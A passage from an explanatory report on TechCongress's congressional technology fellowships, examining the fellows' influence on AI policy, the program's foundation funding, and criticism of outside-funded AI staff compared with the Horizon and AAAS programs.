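Fellows can most plausibly claim influence on hearings, because a few staff members do most of the preparation. TechCongress says a fellow helped organize the May 2023 Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. At the hearing, Altman called for a government agency to license powerful AI systems. Six months later, Thune introduced a bill that relied on self-certification instead of licensing. TechCongress counts both the hearing and the bill as achievements, which is consistent with its aim of informing Congress without favoring a particular policy, but makes it hard to tell from them which way fellows move AI policy.

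The clearest published example of a fellow's research being used at a hearing concerns companies' foreign ties rather than AI. Lars Erik Schönander, a 2024 fellow on the Senate Small Business Committee, used public records to look for these ties among companies in a federal research program. Senator Joni Ernst then criticized one of the companies at a hearing because its chief executive sat on the boards of investment companies linked to a Chinese state-owned bank.

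Fellows' influence on the text of a bill is harder to show because Congress doesn't publish who wrote which lines. Their influence on enacted law is even harder to show because so few AI bills pass. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed one enacted AI law as of January 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Klobuchar cosponsored it, but her fellow Luo would have been new to the office when the Senate passed it in mid-February 2025.

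Smaller AI measures can become law as part of the annual defense bill, and Joel Burke, a 2022 TechCongress fellow, says that amendments Burke drafted became law this way. Burke connects both this kind of work and the AI Insight Forums with Senator Rounds's office. The forums were a series of closed meetings that senators held with AI experts in late 2023. Burke's TechCongress placement, however, was with Representative August Pfluger of Texas, on technology, defense and energy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists Burke as a former "AI Fellow" for Rounds, who was one of the senators with an FAS AI fellow in 2023. TechCongress brought Burke to Congress, but Burke probably did the AI work later, under a different program.

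## Who pays for the fellows, and the dispute over outside funding

Host offices can't pay TechCongress fellows, so donors cover the stipends. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Techcongress Foundation*, TechCongress's annual income grew from $2.5 million in 2021, the year it left New America, to $3.2 million in 2022, $3.7 million in 2023 and $4.6 million in 2024. Nearly all of this came from contributions. The only other income in 2024 was $723 from investments.

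Spending reached $2.9 million in 2024, and TechCongress ended the year with net assets of $6.2 million, enough for about two more years at that rate. Some of that money is probably for future fellows rather than surplus, because charities usually record a multi-year grant as income when the funder promises it.

The AI Safety Fellowship was expensive relative to TechCongress's total spending. A one-year stipend of $190,000 equals about 6.6% of what TechCongress spent in 2024, and six would come to $1.14 million, or 39%. TechCongress dates the group to January 2025, so most of the cost should appear in the 2025 accounts.

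### The foundations

Bordelon (2023) reported in the Politico article *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that TechCongress started with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Travis Moore told Politico that it had since moved away from tech money. TechCongress now refuses donations from companies and relies largely on foundations.

Knight Foundation has given the most. In 2018, it promised $1 million to expand the program from six fellows to 16 by 2020 (*TechCongress to promote better technology policy making and leadership in Congress*). It made a larger grant in 2022. According to TechCongress, Knight expected that grant to bring 60 more technologists to Congress by 2026, with annual classes of 24 and permanent congressional jobs for a third of the fellows. TechCongress has placed about 75 people since 2022, but its class of 2026 had only 16.

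Hewlett first gave TechCongress a small planning grant, listed in Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress*, and then four grants for general operations. Hewlett wants both parties to hire technologists themselves, so that Congress no longer needs TechCongress. Ford Foundation's *Techcongress Foundation* records a one-year grant, partly for hiring staff. Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two grants for general support.

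| Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Foundation | November 2018 | $1,000,000 |
| Hewlett Foundation | November 2019 | $68,034 |
| Hewlett Foundation | October 2021 | $250,000 |
| Hewlett Foundation | May 2022 | $200,000 |
| Knight Foundation, as announced by TechCongress | 2022 | $2,500,000 |
| Hewlett Foundation | July 2023 | $500,000 |
| Ford Foundation | November 2023 | $615,000 |
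| Packard Foundation | 2023 | $450,000 |
| Hewlett Foundation | September 2024 | $250,000 |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $450,000 |

The size of Knight's 2022 grant is in doubt. Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021), a directory entry since updated, lists it as $2.25 million.

The grants from 2021 to 2024 total about $4.8 million, roughly a third of TechCongress's income over those four years. Other foundations gave some of the rest. Democracy Fund's *TechCongress Foundation*, for example, lists TechCongress as a grantee without giving an amount. But most of the income can't be traced to a donor through the grants above, and charities like TechCongress don't have to name their donors in public tax filings.

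This makes one of TechCongress's main safeguards hard to check. TechCongress says that no single funder provides more than 25% of its budget, but Knight must have come close. Its $2.5 million grant, spread evenly over four years, is $625,000 a year, which would be 26% of spending in 2022 and 22% in 2024. The whole grant would be about 77% of income in the year it was promised. TechCongress presumably counts only the part of a grant it uses each year, but it doesn't explain the calculation.

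### Open Philanthropy and the unnamed donors

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. There is no known published grant from Open Philanthropy to TechCongress, for its AI safety program or anything else.

The donor behind one large grant is unclear. Cause IQ's *Techcongress Foundation* lists $622,825 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, slightly more than Ford gave. The community foundation manages donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants, and tax filings name the foundation instead of the donor. The money could have come from Moskovitz, Hoffman or someone with no public connection to AI.

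The same charity has given millions of dollars to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a fellowship program that Open Philanthropy helped create, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. This is weak evidence that TechCongress and Horizon share a donor, because the charity passes on money from many of the richest people in technology. The two programs are on good terms, but that doesn't show that they share funding. Their fellows toured Capitol Hill together in January 2026, and Horizon fellows came to the TechCongress launch event.

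No source identifies who funded the AI Safety Fellowship. The TechCongress announcement gives the stipend but no funder, and none of the foundation grants above mentions the program. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Commitments from Across Technology Ecosystem* (July 2024) listed money from the Kapor Foundation for "fellowships within federal agencies." The timing fits, but the White House didn't say which fellowships. Kapor was also dividing nearly $1.5 million among several projects, so it is unlikely to have paid for all six fellows.

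If TechCongress paid all six fellows for a full year, a single donor covering the $1.14 million would have far exceeded the 25% limit on a budget the size of 2024's. So either several donors shared the cost, the budget grew a lot in 2025, or the agencies paid for part of it.

### What Politico reported

Much of the criticism of outside-funded AI staff goes back to October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The investigation was mainly about Horizon, which Open Philanthropy had effectively set up the year before, with nearly $3 million for what became the first class of fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three leaders of the work on AI legislation, had Horizon fellows. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI and whose fellow had come directly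 from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the fellows' funders had an interest in the laws the fellows worked on. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Critics thought licensing would favor both companies, since few others could afford to meet the requirements. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the companies that build them and so help smaller competitors.

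Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The transfer addresses his personal profit, but the charity still has more to spend if Anthropic does well.

Other critics were more worried about the funders' beliefs. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that concern about human extinction would distract Congress from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress might pass only one round of AI rules before losing interest, so choosing the wrong subject could have serious consequences.

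Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the program doesn't pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks." It also said applicants did not need any particular worldview, but an applicant could reasonably have taken the mention of shared interests as a hint that having them would help.

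TechCongress comes up only in the defense, where Zwetsloot and Levine both mentioned it as another organization that funds technology fellows in Congress. This suggests that Levine did not regard TechCongress as an Open Philanthropy project.

In December, Bordelon wrote about the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which had just placed six AI fellows in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money for the fellows. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the program to the head of AAAS over dinner in July, then asked friends at the companies to contribute. Horizon added $150,000.

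AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing the fellows or their offices. That probably rules out the crudest kind of influence, such as a company placing its own candidate with a friendly senator. But Mundie had already influenced the program by suggesting its subject, timing and focus on Congress, and a donor can affect policy by deciding which kind of expert Congress gets more of.

The December article discusses TechCongress at more length, mostly as a contrast. Moore said that its fellows help offices resist lobbyists. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation criticized company-funded fellowships but called programs like TechCongress and AAAS "a really valuable kind of stopgap." Moore also said that TechCongress avoided fellowships centered on one technology, and that applicants who wanted to work only on AI were a "red flag." About six months later, TechCongress was recruiting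 for the AI Safety Fellowship. The agency program was a temporary exception, but it clearly departed from what Moore had described.

### Criticism since then

The dispute reached the executive branch in July 2024, when Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies about staff paid with outside money who were carrying out Biden's AI order. The letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites Politico's October article. Cruz noted that agencies had met all the 180-day deadlines while hiring only 150 people for AI jobs, and asked who had done the work.

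Cruz suspected that agencies were using the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government while paying their salaries. As Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported, the Government Accountability Office had found in 2022 that the government's personnel office didn't know how often agencies used the law.

Cruz did not mention TechCongress, but its AI Safety Fellowship, which had just finished taking applications, fit his description almost exactly. Whether the fellows served under that law is not public. TechCongress lists Cruz among the senators who have hosted its fellows, so he had also benefited from this kind of arrangement.

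The letter's broadest claim was that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside. Its examples of funders were Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Both made fortunes in technology, but a rich donor's views sometimes conflict with the industry's.

Export controls on AI chips are a good example. The Washington Examiner noted that Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow while his office was drafting letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the best chips. Nvidia has a lot to lose from such rules and was one of the companies that funded the AAAS fellows. Banks's office did not say whether its fellow had worked on the bill.

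The Washington Examiner raised a different conflict in April 2026, involving Ben Buchanan, who joined the Biden White House from a Georgetown University center funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. Buchanan helped design the chip controls, which Anthropic later supported. However, the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, so a donor was not simply paying for a White House adviser. The Examiner also acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

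Most criticism of TechCongress itself has been political. InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*, a profile from the conservative Capital Research Center, notes that Moore worked for a Democrat and organized training for Democratic staff. It also objects to the organization's commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. TechCongress has since changed the wording. In 2023 it said these principles should be "central to all of our work," and it now uses that phrase for "ideological diversity." TechCongress says it still pays $500 to anyone who nominates a successful fellow from an underrepresented group. Its placements, a better test of bias, have been split fairly evenly between the parties.

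### How far the objections apply to TechCongress

Horizon and AAAS also place AI experts in Congress, but they differ from TechCongress in ways that affect how well the objections apply. For some items, the latest public figures are from 2023.

| | TechCongress | Horizon | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | Foundations, plus a donor-advised grant; no company money | Open Philanthropy; $11.8 million from Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures in 2023; other donors | Mostly government, science foundations and nonprofits; five companies paid about 35% for the 2023 AI fellows |
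| Who can take part | Technologists with at least two years' experience or a new graduate degree | People seeking careers in emerging technology policy | Scientists and engineers |
| Where fellows serve | Congress; federal agencies in the one-time AI program | Congress, agencies and think tanks | Congress and agencies |
| Pay | For 2026, TechCongress offered $96,750 a year mid-career and a $73,500 annual rate early-career | Salary paid through Horizon | Salary paid through AAAS |
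| AI focus | Nine of 16 biographies mentioned AI in 2026 | AI is a main subject, along with biosecurity | Six AI fellows among more than 270 in 2023 |
| Safeguards | 25% limit per funder; funders have no say in selection, training or offices; conflict-of-interest statement | Says it does not screen for views or direct fellows to offices | Said companies had no say in selection or placement |

Good Ventures alone gave Horizon more than three times TechCongress's 2023 income. Horizon therefore depends much more on the priorities of the couple behind Good Ventures than TechCongress appears to depend on any single donor.

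The complaint that AI companies pay for the staff who help regulate them does not apply to TechCongress as it now operates. But Stretton went further, saying fellows shouldn't work on any issue where their funder has specific policy interests, and foundations have those too. According to the White House, Ford was also paying for academic experts on AI and civil rights, so under Stretton's rule, a fellow supported by Ford should probably stay away from bills on algorithmic discrimination.

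Almost every foundation willing to pay for technology fellows cares about technology policy, so ruling out funders with an interest in it would be too strict. It matters more whether a grant is tied to a subject and whether the public can see who gave it. Most of TechCongress's foundation grants are for general support, which gives funders little control over a fellow's work. TechCongress does less well on disclosure. David Skaggs, a former chairman of the congressional ethics office's board, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." TechCongress could disclose more by naming the donor behind the Silicon Valley grant, if the donor agreed, and by saying who paid for the AI Safety Fellowship.

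Refusing company money also doesn't address fellows' own ties to industry. A fellow can hope for a job at a technology company and have nothing to declare on the conflict-of-interest statement. This is a problem with permanent staff too, so it isn't a reason to single out fellowships.

The worry about a focus on extreme risks has less basis. TechCongress's fellows in Congress are mostly generalists. Some of the agency fellows worked closer to catastrophic risk, but TechCongress also meant that program to address AI's present harms. Raji's concern applies much better to Horizon, though even Horizon's fellows disagree with each other, and some have published essays arguing against the apocalyptic view of AI.

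Defenders of all three programs most often say that Congress needs the help. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Bordelon that congressional offices remain "woefully underfunded and understaffed," especially on technology. This is a good argument for having fellows, but it doesn't justify accepting money from any particular donor. TechCongress has paid for its fellows without company money for years, and AAAS ran its much larger regular program in 2023 without money from the five AI companies.

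Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute objected that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them. This objection applies to TechCongress whoever pays. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could. Wyden's aide said that more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for fellowships. TechCongress's total spending in 2024 was small, at about $5,400 for each member of Congress.
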